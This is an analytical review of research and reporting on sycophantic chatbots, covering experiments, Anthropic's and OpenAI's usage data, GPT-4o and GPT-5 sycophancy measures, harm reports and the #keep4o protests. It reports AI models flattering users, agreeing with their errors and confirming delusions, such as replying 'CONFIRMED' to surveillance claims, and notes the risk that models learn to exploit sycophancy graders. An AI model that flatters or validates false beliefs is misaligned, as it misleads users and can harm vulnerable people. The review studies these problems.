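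Rathje and colleagues found more direct evidence that sycophantic chatbots inflate people's self-image. After talking to one, people were more likely to consider themselves better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar effect after three weeks and found no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. The effect may fade, or it may depend on the topic or the chatbot used for comparison.

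Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, two parts of sycophancy that usually occur together. One-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. A company could therefore plausibly keep much of what people enjoy about a sycophantic chatbot while giving them a fairer account of the facts.

### A task with a measurable result

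A chatbot's help is easier to judge when the task has a measurable result. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, one of which was supposed to identify people with high incomes. Each program contained four planted errors, and the students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it with a chatbot's help.

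Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both ran on the same model and received the same analysis of the student's misconceptions, but only the sycophantic one was told to go along with those misconceptions. It was designed to agree with students rather than give them heavy praise.

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% improvement was statistically indistinguishable from none. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received irrelevant code, and spent several more exchanges trying to make that code run.

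The students nevertheless gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. With only 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference in either direction, but the ratings showed no gap to match the difference in results.

Half of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another five noticed only differences such as formatting or depth of explanation. The other seven described something related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Many of the other students had sensed a difference but attributed it to how they had asked their questions. One student thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. In the interview, the same student called agreement from chatbots a warning sign and said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude".

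This student had a settled opinion about flattery but didn't apply it, apparently because the chatbot's agreement looked like a normal response to a bad question. Sycophancy harmed the accuracy of students' beliefs less if they used chatbots often, but frequent users were no better at noticing it.

### When flattery lowers trust

In some experiments, people trusted the flattering chatbot less. In an early one, reported in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), Carro had one group answer factual questions with the help of a chatbot designed to be sycophantic, while another group used the standard ChatGPT. Participants had to use their chatbot at first, but could later choose whether to continue. Those with the sycophantic chatbot said they trusted it less and were less likely to keep using it. The models are now old, but the result is still useful because it includes what people chose as well as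 what they said.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, suggest why results differ. They assigned 224 people to chatbots that were either complimentary or neutral, and that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept a consistent position. Moving towards the user's opinion made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust in it, but increased trust in a neutral one. Compliments may have made people suspicious of the agreement that followed, while agreement from a neutral chatbot may have seemed like an honest judgement.

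One of Cheng and colleagues' results is consistent with this. A chatbot's endorsement raised people's trust in its integrity, but by less when the reply was also warm and human-like. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the warm style did not protect people's judgement.

How easily people can check an answer probably matters as well. Carro's participants could verify the chatbot's answers, whereas Bo's students mostly lacked the knowledge to do so. One student remarked that wrong information is easy to identify if you know the field. Someone who asks whether she treated her sister badly can't look up the answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a case in between, where a user is likely to get an affirming reply whether she asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Asking both questions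 exposes the problem, but most people have only one hunch and so ask only one.

People also want different things from different conversations. Someone describing a quarrel may partly want to feel understood, but that is little use to someone who needs the right answer to a factual question. The alternative chatbot matters too. Carro compared a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary ChatGPT, while Cheng compared one with a chatbot that told people they were in the wrong, which few people enjoy hearing.

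These experiments don't separate the effects of the topic, how obvious the flattery is, and how easily users can check what the chatbot says, so it is hard to say which matters most. Together, their results are consistent with the mixed reaction to HH, whose praise was probably easier to recognize as flattery in mock prompts than in answers to real questions.

### Warning people about flattery

If people approve of flattery only because they don't recognize it, a warning should reduce their approval. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict with the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Some people saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation, in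 one of three versions:

- a statement that the chatbot was an AI and not human
- a warning that it might agree with and validate them "even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a further sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

Telling people they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy reduced people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective and their intention to return, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning detectably changed how much people felt the chatbot understood and cared for them.

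Neither warning significantly reduced people's belief that they were right or increased their willingness to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them, but the warnings may have had a small effect on that influence that the experiment could not confirm, or none at all. The two warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 drop in trust in the chatbot's competence. The margins of error allow for a fall in that belief of up to about 0.2, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would be large enough to matter.

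Even so, knowing about flattery may not neutralize it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite 2010 marketing research by Chan and Sengupta suggesting that flattery can influence people even when they recognize it as insincere. They also suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, because people readily believe that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. For example, a user can read that a chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong and still conclude that she is right this time.

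The experiment did not quite test whether people endorse flattery. The banner described only what the chatbot might do. Participants learned what it had done in their own conversations at the end of the study, when the researchers told them all that it had been instructed to take their side and that its support was not a real judgement. By then they had already given their ratings, and the researchers did not ask them to rate it again.

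### Asking people again later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked people to reconsider their ratings. They built a browser extension that prompted users to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini soon after it took place. If a user later opened an email on a related subject, the extension showed her the original exchange again, with a question about whether she would now rate it differently. For example, a user who had asked for travel advice might see the question when she opened her booking confirmation.

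Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust fell in 32 of these conversations and rose in 8. Participants who changed their minds often said that they had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere. One, relying on an answer from ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

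The result is tentative. Trust was the only one of five qualities whose average changed significantly, and only just (p = 0.045). The researchers did not vary how sycophantic the chatbots were, and most of the conversations they recorded were about homework. A fall in trust may therefore reflect an ordinary mistake rather than flattery.

Answering the repeated questions made one participant more aware of how readily chatbots affirm their users, and she decided that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high". Her case shows that reflection can make a person more critical of praise she had previously accepted. But she was describing chatbots' feedback in general, and did not say she no longer approved of a particular flattering response.

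Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they told participants that a chatbot's praise was unearned and then asked whether they still approved of it. Nor do they appear to have followed up after a plan the chatbot had praised succeeded or failed. They could fill much of this gap with a small change to the live chats about conflicts. After the usual ratings, they could explain how the chatbot had worked, show each participant a candid reply to the same story, and ask for new ratings, both then and some weeks later. Participants may disown their earlier ratings to save face once they learn that the chatbot was set up to flatter them, so researchers would have to allow for this.

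*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzes online discussions about ChatGPT rather than running an experiment. Some users lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realized that their confidence rested on flattery. Others knew about the flattery and welcomed the validation, and some of them defended it by appealing to principles of psychotherapy. People who post about the flattery are too unusual a group to show which reaction is more common.

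## What ratings and usage data from deployed chatbots show

The experiments used chatbots that researchers had set up, but companies have records of people using chatbots for their own purposes. A few of these records also show what happened next. For example, someone who sends a message that a chatbot wrote for her may return to the same conversation to complain about the result.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead users

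In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's records to look for what they call disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of crowd workers' ratings.) By their definition, a conversation disempowers a user to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with those values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, so the last two criteria come close to testing what she would endorse.

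Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. A user who has Claude write all her messages to her boyfriend would count, even if every message says exactly what she means. The researchers looked separately for signs that distortion had occurred, such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief.

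To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard, because a program that always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

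The ratings come from a second sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in the affected conversations with the share in the whole sample.

| Type of distortion | Example | Severe potential in the December sample | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where distortion seemed to have occurred |
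|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's belief that her relatives are spying on her | About 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and tells her to leave | About 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action | Claude writes a user's messages to a romantic interest, and she sends them unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

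Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright invention. In severe cases, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to users who described surveillance by intelligence services or said they were prophets. Users generally asked for this validation and then built on it.

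Users also rated these conversations favourably, even when they seemed to have adopted the false beliefs. Some had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships because of those beliefs. Most still held them and had learned nothing that would change their ratings.

The users in the third row had often learned something new. After sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had accepted the drafts and later rejected them. No published account of HH's week contains such a change of mind within one person. But these users rejected words written in their name rather than praise. Some may also have regretted a message only because it led to a quarrel or a rejection, which even a well-judged message can do.

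The low ratings in the last column result partly from the method. The classifiers recognized these two types of distortion largely by expressions of regret, and someone who tells Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. If a hundred people sent messages drafted by Claude and ninety were glad they had, the classifiers would mainly pick out the other ten. Anthropic's summary of the research, that users rate such exchanges poorly when they appear to have acted on them, is therefore too broad. The result applies to people who regretted what they did. Anthropic does note an exception for users who had adopted false beliefs.

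The high ratings for conversations with mere potential should also be interpreted carefully. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated replies that challenged them. People who discuss their relationships might also be more generous than programmers annoyed by broken code, although Sharma and colleagues say the pattern was consistent across subjects. Clicking either thumb sends Anthropic the full text of the conversation, which may deter people embarrassed by what they wrote.

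The ratings make it unlikely that users generally notice these features and dislike them. Sharma and colleagues suggest a conflict between short-term approval and long-term interests, but say the ratings could instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". For example, a woman who hates writing to her ex-husband about money may hand the task to Claude, understand what she is giving up, and be glad of her choice for years. The classifier could flag her conversations along with those of someone who has stopped trusting her own judgement.

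Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, then used the reward model to select the best reply to each. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The reward model neither favoured disempowering replies, as users appeared to, nor penalised them, so a company that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training could not rely on a reward model like this one to offset users' apparent preference.

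In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common during 2025, most sharply around June. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, and calls reducing it "necessary but not sufficient". A conversation can have potential for disempowerment without any flattery, for example when a chatbot writes somebody's break-up message.

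All this evidence comes from a company studying its own product. In a separate post, Anthropic concedes that outside researchers must rely on analyses often designed to answer the companies' questions, or on public datasets that lean towards casual use. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar breakdown of ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Such a breakdown would be more direct evidence about HH.

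### Heavy use of ChatGPT and well-being

OpenAI had already examined how ChatGPT affected people before it released the GPT-4o update HH. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) combined a survey, an automated analysis of more than three million conversations, and a month-long trial conducted with the MIT Media Lab. They studied emotional attachment and did not measure or vary flattery.

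The November 2024 survey drew 4,076 responses through a pop-up on ChatGPT's website. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", people who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation. The rest came from randomly selected users of the same feature. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. Only a minority of each group did.

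The groups' conversations differed more than their answers. Power users' conversations more often contained signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Among roughly 6,000 power users, most showed any given sign rarely or never, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations, and those few would barely affect an average over all users.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave the full results of the trial. The team recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but one averaged nearly 28 minutes.

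People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialized less with other people at the end of the month, after allowing for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They also reported more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, they found that the heaviest users socialized significantly less than they had at the start and had become significantly more dependent.

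Although the trial was randomized, it didn't randomly assign how much time people spent with the chatbot. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may talk to a chatbot more and also feel lonelier by the fourth, even if the chatbot has no effect on her. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day doesn't remove this problem. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across all participants, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

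The random assignment offers firmer but still limited evidence about design. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. But the type of chatbot also changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. People who talk to a text chatbot for ten minutes may differ from those who talk to the engaging voice for ten minutes, so groups matched on time are no longer fully random.

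Heavy use is therefore a warning sign, whether it causes loneliness or results from it. A company that judged loyalty by counting visits would rank the people who were doing worst among the product's most loyal users.

### Sycophancy in GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the models' sycophancy. In an offline test, OpenAI gave them a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040, where lower is better. In random samples of live responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

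The live figures are more informative about everyday use, but OpenAI called them preliminary and gave only the relative change. A fall of 75% could mean a drop from 40 responses in a hundred to 10, or from 4 to 1. The company also compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, more than three months after withdrawing HH, so the figures measure the change from the version people were still using that summer. OpenAI has not published HH's score.

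OpenAI reduced sycophancy partly by scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward signal. This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed, and carries the same risk that a model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. If OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, the offline test would not reveal such exploitation.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in offline evaluation. It adds that "reducing sycophancy can come with reductions in user satisfaction", but does not say how large the reductions were or how OpenAI measured satisfaction, and it stresses that GPT-5 brought other gains. The statement is consistent with HH's success in A/B tests, and it means that OpenAI was prepared to lose some approval to reduce flattery. It does not show whether the less satisfied users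 would have preferred candour if they had thought about it.

OpenAI kept trying to please users. It adjusted GPT-5 after complaints about the model's manner, and Altman wrote that "Most users should like GPT-5 better soon", in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal. He thought the real solution was to let people customize ChatGPT's style much more.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran an independent test of GPT-4o and GPT-5. They had another language model play a user who was drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or invented science, and ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants graded every reply for faults such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and for good behaviour such as pushing back. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting both frequency and strength. GPT-5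 showed only slightly more good behaviour than GPT-4o, and it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

Their ratio is close to the one from OpenAI's offline test, but the two measure different things, and the research assistants agreed with each other only moderately. More unusually, Kirgis and colleagues also ran the same conversations through the API, the connection that programmers and most researchers use. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly there as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. A researcher who used only the API would have greatly overstated the improvement ChatGPT's users experienced. When the team tested one API model again two months later under the same name, its behaviour had reversed.

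Tests of later models suggest further improvement. According to Digital Trends, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report in October 2026, researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. Both results concern vulnerable users, so they provide little evidence about whether the newer models overpraise a bad restaurant plan.

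OpenAI's own recent figures similarly focus on conversations about distress and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) credits an update of 3 October 2025 with cutting responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80% in conversations involving mental or emotional distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update. By October 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. A model could meet that standard and still flatter users in everyday conversations, such as when they share their creative writing.

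### Return visits as a measure of success

In its August 2025 post on ChatGPT's aims, OpenAI said that it still paid attention to whether users return "daily, weekly, or monthly", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Frequent, short visits could mean that people are getting useful help quickly, but they also fit someone who asks ChatGPT every morning whether her partner still loves her.

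Citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months later, in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

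A company can meet a target for daily users by attracting more people or by getting existing users to return more often. Suppose 700 people each use a chatbot three days a week, which makes 300 users on an average day. That average would rise 5%, to 315, if 35 more people used the chatbot three days a week, or if 105 existing users each added one day a week. Nobody can tell from the total alone which of these happened.

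Dependence also raises the number of daily active users. Sharma and colleagues found severe reliance on Claude in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, and describe users who consulted it before almost every action and became distressed at the thought of losing access. Such users are too few to explain a 5% rise on their own, but milder dependence could also contribute.

HH would have helped OpenAI meet a target like this, because test users had returned to it more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting indicates that a measure which had favoured HH in April was still a company-wide goal in October. This does not mean OpenAI would release such a model again, and they do not report that the target led the company to relax the safeguards it had promised in May.

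### Reports of harm and lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. When their article appeared in November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. By October 2026, according to Digital Trends, people had filed at least 13 suits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. The second figure may include suits that don't involve a death, so the two can't be compared directly. The Journal's report also linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, though some of the cases involved other models.

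These reports show that some people in crisis were talking to ChatGPT, sometimes for hours a day, but not how many of those crises it caused. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Many of them would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT. To measure its contribution, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use chatbots have such crises.

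A transcript can still show what a chatbot did in a particular case. Whatever a corporate recruiter in Toronto believed or felt beforehand, ChatGPT falsely told him that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to act on that belief by contacting national security agencies.

Very little of this evidence concerns HH specifically. In March 2025, before HH's release, Altman and other executives began receiving strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The reporters also describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, continuing long after HH's withdrawal. The reports are therefore mainly evidence about other versions of GPT-4o, including GG, which remained in use for much longer.

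## Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, as reports of harm accumulated, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and thousands of people asked for it back. Many had used it for months, compared it with its replacement, and explained in writing why they preferred it. This suggests that people can still like a flattering chatbot after thinking about it.

### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August, the day GPT-5 became the default. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had the old model write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Within days Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and OpenAI restored the model for paying users. The Fortune article *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company planned to watch how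 many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

In September, after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. People who wanted GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it during the conversations they wanted it for.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because the total presumably included free users, who could not. If a hypothetical 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The figure also excludes people who had already left ChatGPT, and includes people who used GPT-4o once a week only on the day they used it.

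It isn't clear how many people 0.1% represents. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, the number would be 800,000.

After 13 February, business and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular purpose, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers could also still use a version of GPT-4o through the API, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users building their own replacements that way. But Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024, before GG or HH, so it may not have been the model these users missed.

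The protesters were not defending HH either, since OpenAI had withdrawn it for sycophancy in April. The GPT-4o of August was presumably GG or a later revision. It was probably also the version that behaved worse than GPT-5 when Kirgis and colleagues tested both on ChatGPT's website while both were available, so the protesters were still defending a sycophantic model.

### What the protesters wrote

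Researchers could collect protesters' posts on X through the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers nine days in August, and Wu's study covers eight months. The table gives shares of all the posts in Lai's sample and of the 57,419 posts in Wu's sample with enough text to interpret. A post can count in more than one row.

| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
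| Sample | 1,482 English posts and replies from 381 accounts | 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts |
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Coding | Two people independently coded every post | GPT-4o mini applied the researcher's categories |
| Attachment or trust | 27% | 15% |
| Style and quality of replies | No separate category | 12% |
| Practical dependence | 13% | 5% |
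| Loss of choice, or users' rights | About 23% | 12% |

The columns are not directly comparable. Wu's percentages are lower partly because GPT-4o mini found explicit reasons in only 40% of posts. Among those posts, 37% cited trust or an emotional bond, 31% the model's style, and 29% users' rights. Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons on 200 posts. One human coder's agreement with the majority of five models ranged from moderate to good across the main categories (Cohen's kappa of 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

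Practical dependence was rarer than the 13% of posts Lai classed as instrumental, because most of those were about feeling validated, respected or understood. Only 3.7% of all posts were about productivity. Attachment may have been more common than Lai's 27%, which evidently leaves out the largest category, the 33% of posts that treated GPT-4o as more than a tool. Attachment also seems to vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which sorted 150 posts about the switch to GPT-5, found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

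The 23% for lost choice is an estimate from Lai's accuracy figures. An automatic word search found 72 posts stating that OpenAI had taken the choice away. Human coders agreed about 42 of them, but those 42 were only 12% of the posts the coders had identified themselves, which implies a total of about 340. Lai argues that losing the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Of the 31 posts with the language of compulsion, such as "forced", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no complaint about choice. But 31 posts is a small sample, and the word "choice" counted as rights language, so the method partly builds in the connection.

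Users gave understandable reasons in their posts. One had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Another wrote that it "calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed". Someone who called the chatbot Rui said that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others found GPT-5 less creative, or worse at noticing how they felt. Some objected on principle, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." None of the people Lai quotes asked for unearned praise.

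In a podcast interview reported by Windows Central, Altman said it was great that ChatGPT had become less of a "yes man", but that some users had begged for the old manner back. He recalled them saying, "I've never had anyone in my life be supportive of me", and that no parent had ever told them they were doing a good job. He was discussing changes to ChatGPT's manner in general, not specifically the removal of GPT-4o.

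In remarks quoted by Futurism, Altman also distinguished people who had a one-sided emotional bond with ChatGPT from "hundreds of millions of other people" who had got used to its validation and support. If he is right, far more people shared a mild form of the protesters' preference than protested. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help some people who are socially ostracised or neurodivergent, for instance by letting them practise social skills. She added that some would grieve for GPT-4o much as they would for a friend.

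### Warmth, continuity and unearned praise

Suppose a woman shows a weak poem about her late brother to a chatbot she has used for a year. The chatbot can be gentle and acknowledge what the poem means to her. It can remember her brother's name and sound as it did last month. It can also tell her that the poem is ready to publish. She may value the warmth, the continuity and the praise, but only the praise is sycophantic, because the poem doesn't deserve it.

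In a single reply, warmth is fairly easy to tell apart from unearned endorsement. *FIGS* (2026) tested a method for measuring sycophancy on 50 pairs of replies to people asking for advice or support. Both replies in a pair had the same warm opening and reasoning, but one reached the conclusion the facts supported, while the other just agreed with the user. The method's grader told them apart in 48 pairs. An older scoring method had flagged some merely warm replies as sycophantic.

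Praise also differs from agreement. A chatbot agrees when it adopts the user's position, and it praises when it rates the position, the work or the person highly. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what users contribute, as in the poem example. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreement with false claims and praise of the user are also separate behaviours inside language models, though the researchers counted all exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not it was deserved.

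Training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic, even though readers can tell the two traits apart. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for warmth. The warm models' error rates were higher by about 7 percentage points on unmodified questions, 11 when users stated a false belief, and 12 when users also expressed emotion. Users who want only a kinder chatbot may therefore get one that is also more likely to agree with their mistakes.

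Wu categorised #keep4o posts by their reasons for valuing GPT-4o, with one category for its warmth, humour or tone and another for a trusted relationship with it. Of the 7,002 posts that valued its style, 42% also cited the relationship, and only 11% gave no other reason. Many of these users seem to have valued the model's manner as part of a longer history with it.

Many protesters called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, suggests that the models' empathy stayed the same. If that is right, some protesters may have missed GPT-4o's familiarity, or its readiness to agree, and mistaken it for warmth.

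Neither Lai nor Wu can show how many protesters valued unearned praise. Wu has no category for it, and Lai's category for validation combines people who felt flattered with people who felt respected or remembered. Users who miss such praise are also unlikely to call it unearned, since they may believe they earned it. Altman's anecdote comes closest to direct evidence, because he presents these users as wanting the yes-man back. But a user whose parents never told her she was doing a good job may well have earned the praise.

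### Protest as evidence of endorsement

A reasoned post in defence of GPT-4o is better evidence of an endorsed preference than a thumbs-up for HH. Many protesters had used both models, unlike users in an A/B test. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, those who went back to it had to pay and select it over the default. Many had also heard that their attachment was unhealthy and still stood by it. In Wu's study, 3,563 posts, or 13% of those that made a demand, objected to stigma, such as portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional.

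The protesters aren't a representative sample of GPT-4o's users, because people who were glad to see it go had no reason to use the hashtag. In Lai's dataset, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, while more than half of all accounts posted only once. People who are trying to persuade a company may also sound more certain, or more distressed, than they are.

The protesters may also have been less informed than they seemed when they reflected on their preference. The novelist who got a compliment every Sunday could have compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 for months and still signed the petition. GPT-4o may also have helped create the preference for it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

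Even with these caveats, the protests are fairly good evidence that some people endorse having a warm and familiar chatbot, and that some will defend a sycophantic model while knowing its reputation. The protests don't by themselves show that these users endorse the sycophancy, because someone can value a chatbot without approving of everything it does.

### Choosing a tone in advance

OpenAI first responded to the complaints about GPT-5 by making the default version warmer. The change, announced on 15 August 2025, added small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", which OpenAI described as "not flattery". It also said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy (Dataconomy, 2025). Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* remarked that the company had not explained how praising users' messages differed from sycophancy. The difference ought to depend on whether the question is good. If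 a chatbot calls every question good, rather than one in ten, the praise teaches the user nothing about her question.

The new default also reached people who had not asked for it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported a backlash. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was "leaking into responses" where it had not appeared before. One default could not satisfy both this developer and the people who found GPT-5 cold.

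By January 2026, OpenAI let users pick a base style, such as Friendly, and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including these options. These changes met users' request for warmth better than their request for continuity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that GPT-4o's remaining users still felt that GPT-5.2 wasn't on the same wavelength, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model.

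Choosing Friendly should not permit flattery, because the Model Spec requires an explicit request for it and this choice presumably isn't one. The models may still flatter users who choose Friendly, since training for warmth can make models less accurate.

A setting has advantages over a thumbs-up as evidence of what a user endorses. She chooses it before reading the replies it will affect, so she isn't reacting to a compliment she has just received. She also compares several options and decides for future conversations, including some in which she will want comfort more than accuracy. She is like a smoker who decides to quit a week from now.

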